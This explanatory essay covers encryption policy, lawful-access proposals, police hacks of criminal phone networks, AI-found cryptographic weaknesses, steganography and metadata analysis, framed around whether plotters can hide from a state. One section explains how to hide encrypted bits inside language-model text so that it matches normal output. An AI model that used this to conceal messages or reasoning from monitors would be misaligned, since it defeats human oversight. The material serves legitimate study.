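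An example with small numbers shows how this is possible. Both phones use the public numbers 5 and 23. Alice's private key is 6, so her phone raises 5 to the power of 6, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 8, as her public key. Bob's private key is 15, and the same steps give him a public key of 19. Alice's phone then raises 19 to the power of 6, and Bob's raises 8 to the power of 15. Both phones divide their results by 23 and get a remainder of 2, a number that neither phone sent.

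An eavesdropper could break this toy version by trying every possible private key, but real apps use numbers far too large for that. Mathematicians sometimes find weaknesses in an algorithm. When this happened in December 2026, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy wrote in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (2026) that better algorithms were already available.

Alice's phone uses the shared secret to make a key that scrambles the message. The company's server passes the scrambled text to Bob's phone, which makes the same key and unscrambles it. Signal and similar apps keep changing the key and deleting old ones, so someone who steals the current keys can't use them to unscramble traffic recorded last year. This property is called *forward secrecy*.

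End-to-end encryption protects a message only while it travels between the two phones. The text is readable on both of them, so police who unlock either phone, or put spyware on it, can read the conversation. The company can still see some metadata, such as who contacted whom and when. The recipient can also show the message to anyone. In March 2025, senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist, who could read the messages without breaking the encryption.

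Backups may contain another readable copy. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a summary by the news site anoni.net, Apple holds the keys to data in its iCloud storage service by default. Users who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys to their backups, photos and notes on their own devices, but Apple still holds the keys to their mail, contacts and calendars.

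Alice also has to trust the company to give her Bob's real public key. If it gave her a key belonging to the police instead, her phone would encrypt her messages so that the police could read them. Apps let users detect this by comparing a short code in person, but few people do.

### The case that police are "going dark"

Police and intelligence agencies say they are "going dark", meaning that even when a judge grants a warrant, the company has nothing readable to hand over. After a tribunal ruling in November 2026, a British government spokesperson said that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or parcels, and argued that the online world should be no different (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

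Agencies have a serious argument that encryption hides what they need to see. Metadata can show that two men talk every night, but it may take the content to show whether they are planning a murder. The agencies are also asking for access they used to have, since telephone companies could always tap a line.

The agencies' figures on blocked cases are much weaker than the argument. American courts publish one of the better counts. In 2019 investigators encountered encryption in 464 wiretaps and could not decipher the messages in 438 of them, equivalent to about 14% of the 3,225 wiretaps judges authorised that year. The real problem is probably larger, because police have little reason to request a wiretap on an app they know they can't read. The FBI, by contrast, overstated the problem. It said that in 2017 it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices it had legal authority to search, then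 admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000.

Child abuse reports give a rough measure of what companies can no longer see when they encrypt messages. Meta began making Facebook Messenger end-to-end encrypted by default in December 2023. In 2024 NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for these reports, counted about 29 million incidents, down from 36 million reports the year before, and most of the fall came from Meta. Many reports are duplicates or useless to investigators, so police lost fewer than seven million cases, but some of the missing reports would probably have led to a child in danger. Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern in March 2026, when scanning even unencrypted messages was about to lose its legal basis, according to Agence Europe's *Europol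 fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

### The case against mandated access

The best-known reply is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson and 14 other computer security experts. They argued that a system giving governments access would have to abandon good practices such as forward secrecy, because somebody would need to keep keys that phones would otherwise delete. They also argued that it would add complexity, which leads to more flaws, and create a store of keys or credentials that every foreign spy agency would want to steal. A company with users in 100 countries would have to decide which of those governments to give access.

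Existing wiretap systems give some support to this prediction. Since 1994, an American law known as CALEA has required telephone companies to build in the ability to tap calls. *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), another anoni.net summary, describes evidence given to Canada's parliament by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. According to that evidence, the NSA found a security flaw in every CALEA-compliant telephone switch it tested.

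Citizen Lab also cited Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In late 2024 American officials disclosed that the group had broken into at least nine telecoms companies. It reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps, so China could have learned whom the United States was watching. It also took large numbers of call records and listened to some politicians' calls. American officials then advised likely targets to use end-to-end encrypted apps.

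I think Salt Typhoon proves that police access systems are worth attacking and that large companies can fail to defend them, but not, as is often said, that a back door for the police is a back door for everyone. Much of the intrusion exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, so the hackers would probably have stolen call records even if CALEA had never existed. Canada's signals intelligence agency has argued that its government's proposed access law would improve security by replacing improvised arrangements with standard ones. That may be right about telephone networks, which already hold readable calls, but it is harder to believe about messaging apps, where the government would be adding access that doesn't yet exist.

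Some opponents of mandated access also say that police have gained more from digital technology than they have lost to encryption. *Don't Panic* (2016), a report from Harvard's Berkman Center, argued that many companies would keep data readable because their businesses depended on it, and that networked cameras, cars and household devices would create new sources of evidence. In Canada, the head of the Internet Society, a group that campaigns for an open internet, recommended better forensic laboratories, faster cross-border cooperation and proportionate use of metadata.

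The total amount of evidence has surely grown, but the new evidence does not always replace what encryption hides. A phone's location history may be better than any confession for proving who was at a murder, but it is much less useful for discovering in advance that somebody intends to commit one.

### Four ways to get access

Governments have considered four main ways of reading encrypted messages. Each method exposes different people to harm, and a determined group could evade any of them.

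| Method | What it exposes | How a determined group could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Key escrow: someone stores a copy of every key | Everyone's messages, if the stored keys leak or officials misuse them | Encrypt the text with other software before sending it |
| Silent participant: the company secretly adds the police to a chat | The chosen chats, and everyone's trust that the app shows who is listening | Compare keys in person, or use an app whose makers won't cooperate |
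| Scanning on the device: software checks messages before encryption | Anything on any phone that matches a list, which governments can lengthen | Install an app without the scanner |
| Hacking individual phones | The target's whole phone, and other phones with the same unrepaired flaw | Replace phones often, or keep plans off them |

The US government tried key escrow in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls and whose keys two federal agencies would have held. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could make the chip encrypt a call without giving the authorities a usable means of decrypting it. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

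In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that providers add an investigator to a suspect's encrypted chat as a silent participant, suppressing the usual notice that someone had joined. The encryption would remain intact, and the police could read only the chats they joined. Security researchers objected that the company would have to build an app that could mislead users about who was in a conversation, and that hackers or other governments could exploit this too.

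Unlike the other methods, scanning on the device checks everyone. In 2021 Apple announced software that would compare photographs with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Within weeks researchers had made pairs of unrelated pictures with matching digital fingerprints, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) contrasts two views of this technology. A group of cryptographers argued in 2021 that it amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, says that matching known images is effective and protects privacy. Both could be true of a scanner whose list is short and contains only known abuse images. The cryptographers worry mostly about who would control the list later.

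Hacking affects far fewer people because police usually have to choose a target and spend money on it. The FBI reportedly paid about $900,000 to unlock one phone used by a gunman in the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California. But an agency that keeps a flaw secret instead of reporting it leaves everyone else with that phone model exposed. AI models have recently made flaws much cheaper to find. That helps police, criminals and the engineers who fix the flaws, and I don't know which will gain most.

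Only some of these methods can help a state find *unknown* plotters. Adding a silent participant to a chat or hacking a phone helps only once the police have a suspect. Escrow has the same limit if officials need a warrant for each key, though a state that wanted total surveillance could unlock everything. Scanning needs no suspect, but scanning for plans instead of known photographs would bring back the false alarms discussed earlier.

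### EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM

Police have read encrypted messages on a large scale without a law forcing companies to help. EncroChat sold modified phones for about €1,000 each, plus a subscription. French police found its servers in France and in 2020 used them to send the phones malware that copied messages while they were readable. By 2023 Europol credited the operation with 6,558 arrests and the seizure or freezing of nearly €900 million. British police said they had acted on more than 200 threats to life.

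EncroChat discovered the malware after about two months and told its customers to throw their phones away. Many criminals moved to a rival, Sky ECC. Belgian, Dutch and French police were soon reading messages there too, and in March 2021 they carried out mass arrests. Europol said the police had monitored about 70,000 users.

Some of Sky ECC's customers then moved to ANOM, which the FBI was secretly running. An informant who had sold encrypted phones to criminals had offered the FBI the service while he was developing it. The FBI and Australian police had a hidden master key attached to every message so that they could decrypt a copy. Criminals recommended the phones to one another. After Sky ECC collapsed, the number of active ANOM users roughly tripled to 9,000. By the time police revealed the operation in June 2021, they had collected 27 million messages from about 12,000 devices and made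 more than 800 arrests.

These operations are good evidence for both sides of the going-dark debate. They show that police can bypass strong encryption and get the content, and that this content is valuable, because other data had evidently not led investigators to many of these crimes.

Criminals quickly switched from one compromised service to the next, although GCHQ officials had made the disputed argument in 2018, as Martin recounts, that criminals would not simply switch once an access scheme became known. The new services were no safer, and the criminals had no good way to check what the sellers told them.

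A search for rare attackers is unlikely to have the same success. French police estimated that more than 90% of EncroChat's users in France were criminals, whereas in the earlier example only one adult in a million was a plotter. EncroChat phones were expensive and sold by word of mouth, so the suspects were already concentrated on one network before the police got there. Someone planning an attack alone doesn't need a special phone, and a careful group can use Signal, which is free and has hundreds of times as many law-abiding users as EncroChat had customers.

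Each of these operations also worked only once. Europol said in 2024 that criminals had spread across smaller services and ordinary apps after the takedowns. Defence lawyers in several countries challenged the EncroChat evidence, partly because France kept its hacking method secret.

### The law in December 2026

EU law currently lets companies voluntarily scan private messages for child abuse material, but not end-to-end encrypted ones. This scanning relies on a temporary exception to EU privacy rules, which otherwise restrict it. *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that on 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exception, which lapsed on 3 April. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next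 day that they would keep scanning anyway. In July the EU restored the exception until 3 April 2028. CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* reports that the new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Commission's original 2022 proposal included encrypted messages, but by June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave them out. On 1 December, a leaked document revealed that Ireland, which was chairing the talks for the member states, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could allow scanning on people's devices (Reuter 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The Parliament prefers compulsory scanning aimed only at suspects. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter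 against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thought this far from certain.

The British government has sought access to backups. It can issue a *technical capability notice*, a secret order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. After receiving one in early 2025, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users. The government reportedly dropped that notice and issued another that applied only to Britain, which Apple is challenging. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It will consider whether the notice is lawful in the first half of 2027. The practical effect so far is that police with a warrant can obtain many British users' stored copies of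 their messages, although iMessage itself remains end-to-end encrypted in Britain.

Canada is close to passing a broader law, Bill C-22, which would let the government require communications companies to build in technical capabilities for investigators. The Senate passed it by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December and returned it to the House of Commons with amendments. Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that senators first rejected, by 49 to 13, a safeguard against forcing companies to weaken encryption. One opponent of the safeguard argued that it would damage the law, but also that it was unnecessary because the law didn't affect end-to-end encryption.

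Under the Canadian bill, a company need not decrypt information unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. Companies may also refuse to create a "systemic vulnerability", but the definition leaves out risks that relate only to people under a warrant. The law professor Geist argues in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* (2026) that this leaves room for orders to build access into a system. Police say the bill gives them too little, while nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say it endangers every user (Geist, 2026, *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?*). Signal has said it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

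The United States may instead put pressure on encryption through lawsuits. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services that "recklessly" host abuse material. *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026) notes that the House version omits the act and that Congress had not yet published the final text on 5 December. A court could not hold a company liable only because it used encryption, but lawyers could cite the encryption as evidence of the company's intent, according to the Chinese-language summary *美國國防授權法案協商中的 STOP CSAM Act 與端對端加密* (2026). Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the measure in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*. The group fears that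 companies will weaken their encryption to avoid being sued. Small companies seem most likely to do this, because even a lawsuit they won could ruin them financially.

### What would a ban achieve against a rare attacker?

None of these measures would ban end-to-end encryption outright. A ban would probably catch many ordinary offenders, because most people use whatever app their friends use and never change its settings. Someone who trades abuse images or arranges drug deals on the default app would often keep using it after the company made its messages readable.

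A person secretly preparing a mass killing has much more reason than most people to take trouble to hide their messages. The code for strong encryption is public, and a competent programmer could use it to build a simple messaging tool in a few days, or ask an AI model to do it. Encryption would therefore remain available even if a law removed Signal from a country's app stores. Some attackers are still careless. The Tumbler Ridge attacker described violence to a chatbot whose owner could read the conversations.

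A ban on encryption would do more against groups than against individuals. If each of ten plotters independently has a 10% chance of carelessly discussing the plan on an app the government can read, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. A lone plotter may have nobody to write to, in which case there are no messages to read, encrypted or not.

The best argument for a ban as a way of finding rare attackers, though its supporters seldom make it, is that using an encrypted app might become strong evidence that someone is a plotter. At present it is almost no evidence, because so many innocent people use one. In the country of 100 million adults with 100 plotters, suppose that half the plotters and one innocent person in 1,000 kept using banned software, and that the state could detect all of them. It would have a list of about 100,000 people, 50 of them plotters. Using the software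 would have a likelihood ratio of 500, or about nine bits of evidence, nearly half of what is needed to raise the odds of a one-in-a-million threat to even.

Plotters could undermine this by avoiding forbidden software, as most people would. If only 5% of them used it, the ratio would fall to 50 and the list would contain five plotters. The rest would use the readable app for ordinary conversation and discuss the attack in person, or disguise their encrypted messages as something else. The roughly 100,000 innocent people on the list would include journalists, dissidents, people hiding from abusive spouses and many programmers who ignored the ban. Everyone who obeyed it would have lost some protection against thieves and foreign spies.

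## Which messages would stay hidden from an analyst of unlimited ability?

A state that could not stop plotters from encrypting their messages might try to break the encryption. Most encryption gives only *computational secrecy*. The scrambled text, or ciphertext, contains enough information to identify the message, but nobody knows how to extract it in a reasonable time. A few methods give *information-theoretic secrecy*. Their ciphertext doesn't contain that information, so no amount of computing can recover the message.

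Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, showed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that once a message in an ordinary cipher passes a certain length, only one sensible text fits the ciphertext. For English and a 128-bit key, that length is about 40 letters. An analyst with unlimited computing power could therefore read a longer message by trying every key and keeping the one that gave readable text. A computer trying a billion billion keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all, so a real analyst has to find a shortcut.

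### The one-time pad

The best-known method with information-theoretic secrecy is the *one-time pad*, which encrypts a message with a random key of the same length. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the word ATTACK and they share the key WFJQHB. She numbers the letters from 0 for A to 25 for Z and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, returning to A after Z. A (0) plus W (22) gives W, T (19) plus F (5) gives Y, and the whole word becomes WYCQJL. Bob subtracts the key to get ATTACK back.

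A watcher who intercepts WYCQJL can try all 308,915,776 six-letter keys, but they produce every possible six-letter message, once each.

| Key tried | Message it gives |
|---|---|
| WFJQHB | ATTACK |
| HQADBJ | PICNIC |
| TQPDFU | DINNER |

Alice chose the key at random, so all three keys are equally likely, and the watcher has learned nothing about which message she sent. The ciphertext is equally likely under any two messages of that length, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, which is zero bits of evidence.

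Shannon's proof applies only if the key is perfectly random, nobody else has it and Alice uses it only once. He also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a version with short keys is impossible.

Using a key twice destroys the protection. Suppose Alice sends ITWTHZ the next day with the same key. The watcher can test each guess about the first message by checking what it implies about the second. If the first message was PICNIC, the second is BDWQGQ, and if it was DINNER, the second is PDHQCF. If it was ATTACK, the second is MONDAY, the only readable result of the three.

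The Soviet Union made this mistake in 1942, when the makers of its pads printed about 35,000 pages twice. American codebreakers spent decades exploiting the duplicates in the Venona project and read all or part of about 3,000 messages, which helped to identify the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs.

Long keys are less of a burden than they were for wartime spies. A one-terabyte memory card holds enough key for ten billion messages of 100 characters, so two plotters who met once could exchange a lifetime's supply. But a state that watched everyone might notice the meeting, and the plotters would then have to guard both cards and erase each piece of key after using it. Erasing is difficult because memory cards often retain data that their owners have deleted.

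### How AI has changed codebreaking

Messaging apps connect people who have never met in person to exchange a pad, so they depend on computational secrecy. Two phones agree on a key using public-key cryptography, as in the small-number example above, then scramble the text with a *symmetric cipher*, which uses the same key at both ends. Nobody has proved that either step is hard to break. People trust them because experts have tried for years to break them and failed, and AI has weakened that reason for trust.

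The clearest early sign was an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which show who wrote a message but don't hide its contents. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

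HAWK depends on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but they hadn't shown whether anyone could find one, and the model did. The expected work of breaking the smallest version fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. For HAWK in general, the attack roughly halved the effective key length. Doubling the keys to restore the original strength would have removed most of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. The designers, who included researchers at Leiden University, withdrew HAWK from the competition, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

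Attacks on RSA, an older and widely used public-key system, have also advanced somewhat. RSA is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product forms part of the public key. The company RSA Security began publishing such products as a factoring challenge in 1991, according to Scientific American. The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020 when Eric Lu raised it to 862 bits in September 2026, though he at first gave very few details of his method.

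Keys in normal use are much harder to break. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. The usual formula gives 80 bits for a 1,024-bit key and 110 bits for a 2,048-bit key, the smallest size in normal use. With known methods, breaking a 1,024-bit key would therefore take about 60 times as much work as factoring Lu's number, and breaking a 2,048-bit key would take nearly 70 billion times as much.

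### The ciphers in wide use

The most widely used symmetric cipher, AES, looks much safer than HAWK did. It scrambles each block of text in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length, and researchers practise attacks on versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still takes about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 texts of the attacker's choice. Encrypting them at a trillion texts a second would take more than a trillion years.

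Less-studied ciphers may be more vulnerable. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of texts. The same model found an attack that needs fewer than 2^30 texts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, but a plotter would probably be wrong to choose an obscure cipher in the hope that nobody had studied it.

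The news about public-key cryptography is more worrying. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", although the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

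The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves include X25519, which Signal and most browsers use to agree on keys. He based this mainly on which algorithms the NSA told operators to look for and which it still allows for now. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) notes that the security company Bitsight read the same list as an inventory, not as a claim that anything on it was broken.

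Even if Valsorda is right, many current messages should remain unreadable. Signal and the main browsers now combine X25519 with a newer method designed to withstand quantum computers, usually ML-KEM. The devices agree on one secret with each method and mix the two, so an attacker has to break both. About 70% of browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already has this protection, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The new weaknesses do not affect ML-KEM, according to the joint statement.

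Anthropic had published a separate attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM a few days earlier, on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who had seen the results in advance, called the attack's scale "galactic". The attack would take a large quantum computer far more than 2^1,000 operations, which is much worse than older attacks that are already impractical. The result matters because it means longer keys would strengthen ML-KEM against quantum computers much less than cryptographers had believed. The group expected others to improve the attack, but didn't know whether the improvements would ever threaten ML-KEM in practice. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers.

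Messages sent before the apps added ML-KEM have less protection, because a state that recorded everyone's traffic at the time could decrypt it once it learned how to break the older method. That might expose an old conspiracy or a plotter's contacts, but it could not stop an attack that had already happened.

### Will every cipher fall?

The successful attack on HAWK is weak evidence about other schemes, because it uses a symmetry specific to HAWK and the competition was meant to find such problems before anyone relied on a scheme. People had also broken candidates without AI, including SIKE, a scheme in an earlier NIST competition that they could break in an hour on a laptop. Designers can also use AI to test new ciphers before releasing them, and once they understand an attack, they can often defeat it by lengthening the key or adding rounds.

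In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green gives a reason to expect symmetric ciphers to last longer than public-key ones. The designer of a symmetric cipher can make the scrambling as messy as possible, but a public-key system needs a neat mathematical structure that is easy to compute in one direction and hard to reverse without knowing a secret. People have found only a handful of suitable structures, and too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The HAWK attack combined well-known tools more thoroughly than people had, and Green thinks AI is especially good at that sort of work.

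AI might eventually break every public-key system while leaving symmetric ciphers intact. Cryptographers call this scenario "Minicrypt". Strangers could no longer set up a private conversation online, but two plotters who had once met and agreed on a short key could still talk in secret.

| Method | What the two people must share in advance | What would let a watcher read the ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
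| Public-key cryptography | Nothing secret | A fast solution to one mathematical problem, or to two if the app combines methods |
| Symmetric cipher | A key of 16 to 32 bytes | A much faster way to find the key than trying them all |
| One-time pad | A key as long as all their messages | A stolen, reused or predictable key |

The public record may also understate what a state can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their latest methods secret for good reasons, and a government that made a similar discovery might hide even the fact that it had made one, so that its targets kept trusting their phones. An AI system far ahead of everyone else might read a lot of traffic that outside experts considered safe, but it still could not read a message properly encrypted with a one-time pad.

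### Messages that look like ordinary text and pictures

Encryption hides what a message says but not that somebody sent it. *Steganography* hides the message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998), the computer scientist Christian Cachin defined how well this can work. Let C(x) be the probability that an ordinary sender would send the item x, and S(x) the probability that someone hiding a message would send it. The measure of security is the *relative entropy*

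D = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x)/S(x)]

where the sum covers every possible item. It is the average number of bits of evidence that an ordinary item gives of its innocence. Cachin called a system perfectly secure if D is zero, which happens only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Any test will then flag people with hidden messages exactly as often as it flags everyone else. If D is small but not zero, a watcher who never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction 2^−D of the hidden messages, which is 93% when D is 0.1.

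Perfect security is possible in principle. Suppose Alice and Bob share a secret rule that randomly labels half of all possible holiday photographs 0 and the other half 1. Alice first encrypts her message with a one-time pad, so that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For each bit, she takes photographs until one has the matching label, which takes two attempts on average, and sends that one. Every picture is genuine, and she sends each kind exactly as often as she would have anyway. Each photograph carries one bit, so she must send 29 to convey six letters.

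Language models can hide much more. Suppose a model gives "sunny" a 50% chance of being the next word, and "cold" and "wet" 25% each. Alice writes "sunny" if her next hidden bit is 0, "cold" if the next two are 10 and "wet" if they are 11. Since the encrypted bits are random, each word appears exactly as often as the model would have chosen it. Bob runs the same model on the same text to recover the bits. Real probabilities rarely fit bits this neatly, but *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) describes how to match any probabilities exactly and which procedures carry the most hidden bits. The researchers tested the approach with GPT-2, an early language model, and with models that generate speech and images.

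This text is indistinguishable from the model's normal output, but it may differ from Alice's own writing. An analyst who knew that she wrote her own emails, and wrote them badly, might notice the change. The disguise improves as more people let AI write for them. It also depends on the encryption, because if Alice uses AES instead of a one-time pad, an analyst who could break AES could both find the hidden message and read it.

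Cachin's result also assumes that the watcher observes messages without altering them. A state that controlled the network could use AI to reword every email slightly and recompress every picture, which would scramble most hidden messages without detecting any of them. But it would have to tamper with everyone's messages, and people would soon notice changes to the wording of contracts or poems.

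### The square-root law

A radio signal can be hidden in background noise. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2013) calculated how much information can be sent this way. They assumed that the sender and receiver share a secret in advance, and that the watcher knows the normal noise level and uses the best possible statistical test. Over *n* uses of the channel, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √*n* while keeping the watcher's test little better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, then as *n* increases, either the watcher becomes almost certain to detect the sender or the receiver can't decode the message reliably.

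The square root comes from the total energy of the noise, which over *n* measurements varies by chance by an amount proportional to √*n*. If the energy Alice's signal adds is small compared with that variation, the watcher can't distinguish it from chance. At very low power, the number of bits she can send is proportional to the energy she uses, so it can grow only as fast as √*n*.

If a million uses could safely carry 1,000 bits, 100 million uses could safely carry only 10,000. The total keeps growing with more uses, even as the rate per use falls towards zero. A fairly narrow radio channel allows about two million uses a second, or 170 billion a day. The square root of that is about 416,000, so a day's transmission could hide about 416,000 bits, enough for several thousand words. The real figure depends on the noise and on how much risk Alice accepts, but even if it were 100 times smaller,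 a day's transmission could carry a short set of instructions.

Better sensors would help the watcher, but more skill would not, because the theorem already assumes the best possible test. A state could cut the noise a hundredfold by averaging the readings of 100 equally well-placed receivers with independent noise, and the number of bits Alice could safely send would fall by the same factor. With a receiver beside her transmitter, she could safely send almost nothing. If the watcher doesn't know exactly how strong the background noise should be, Alice may be able to send far more than the theorem's limit, because a slight rise in noise could have an innocent cause.

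A similar law applies to photographs when the sender alters them without knowing exactly what natural pictures look like. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) found in experiments that the amount a sender could hide at a fixed risk of detection grew roughly with the square root of the number of pixels. A sender can escape this limit only by reproducing the cover's probabilities exactly, as with the language model.

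### Mistakes by people and devices

These theorems apply to ideal senders, but real senders make mistakes unrelated to the mathematics. From 2006 to 2008, a programming error in the Debian version of Linux left its random number generator with only 32,768 possible starting points. An attacker could list all the possible keys, though users believed there were astronomically many. Anthropic's models have also found errors in several major cryptographic libraries, so a superhuman analyst would probably look for faulty software before trying to break a sound cipher.

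Language-model steganography is particularly fragile. Different chips can round the model's probabilities differently, and Bob's software may split a sentence into words and word fragments differently from Alice's. Either difference can turn the rest of the message into nonsense. If Alice then resends the message with the same key, she may give the watcher two texts to compare.

Trained spies have also failed to keep their passwords secret. Russian agents living under false identities in the United States in the 2000s hid messages in pictures on public websites. While secretly searching one couple's home in New Jersey, FBI agents photographed a sheet of paper with a 27-character password written on it. The password opened the couple's steganography program, and investigators recovered more than 100 hidden text files.

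## How much do metadata and side channels reveal?

A watcher can learn a lot from an encrypted message without decrypting it. Besides metadata, which can include a phone's location, encrypted traffic has *side channels*, unintended traces such as the size and timing of its packets. Most messaging apps do little to hide these traces, because doing so slows delivery and uses more bandwidth. Hidden machines and buildings have side channels too, such as heat, sound and power use.

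### Places and phone calls

Phone companies know roughly where their customers are, because each call or text goes through a nearby antenna. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of these records for 1.5 million people. Knowing four points, each consisting of an hour and an antenna, was enough to single out the records of 95% of people. By the paper's formula, making the records ten times coarser reduces the share of people who can be singled out by only about a fifth.

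Four points are enough to single out one person because the probabilities multiply. If each point fits one person in 200 and the points are independent, all four fit only one person in 1.6 billion. Real points are not independent, since colleagues share an office and often a train line, but one in 1.6 billion leaves a large margin for such overlap.

Critics objected that people would be much harder to single out in a whole country's data. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this with three months of location records for a million people. Three location points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. Using a model, they estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. A more cautious calculation put the minimum at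 22% with four points and 87% with five.

Location metadata can help the police identify someone they are already looking for. If they know four places a bomber visited and when, they can look for the phone that was there each time. If a new, unregistered phone always travels with an older registered one, they could also infer who is carrying it. But a schoolteacher's movements are as distinctive as a plotter's, so having a unique pattern of movement is no evidence that someone is dangerous.

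Call records reveal more about what people are doing. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University collected the metadata of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from more than 800 volunteers. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) describes a volunteer who probably had an irregular heartbeat, judging by calls to a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. Another probably owned an AR semiautomatic rifle, judging by frequent calls to a gun dealer that advertised them and to a manufacturer's support line.

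These inferences were easy because clinics and shops publish their numbers and have known purposes. Two private mobile numbers don't indicate what a call is about in the same way. Owning a rifle is also weak evidence of a plot, since millions of Americans own one. The researchers described their data as small and unrepresentative in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), but they thought the difficulty for future work would be getting more data, not analysing it.

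The Stanford team also estimated that tracing one suspect's contacts, and then those people's contacts, would reach about 25,000 people. The NSA's telephone programme started from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, so two steps could have reached up to 7.5 million people, or fewer if the suspects shared contacts. Being two steps from a suspect is therefore very weak evidence against anyone.

### Guessing websites from encrypted traffic

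Tor is a free network that hides which websites people visit. It passes each connection through three computers, mostly run by volunteers. Only the first, called the guard, has the user's internet address, and only the last has the website's. But a page full of photographs produces a different sequence of packets from a page of text. In *website fingerprinting*, an attacker visits a list of target pages many times, records the packets, and trains software to recognise each page's pattern.

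Early tests often used a *closed world*, in which users visit only the pages on the attacker's list, so the software only has to choose the closest match. In the *open world*, people also visit millions of other pages, some of which look like a target, and the software must recognise when a visit matches nothing on its list. Visits to target pages are rare, so the base-rate problem applies here too.

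Laboratory traffic is also tidier than real traffic. A researcher's browser typically loads one page at a time over a steady connection, and each recording begins and ends with the page load. Real users open several tabs, play music in the background and run different versions of the browser, and websites change after the software has learned their patterns. An earlier study with real Tor traffic found much lower accuracy than in the laboratory and concluded that the attack worked only for short lists of targets.

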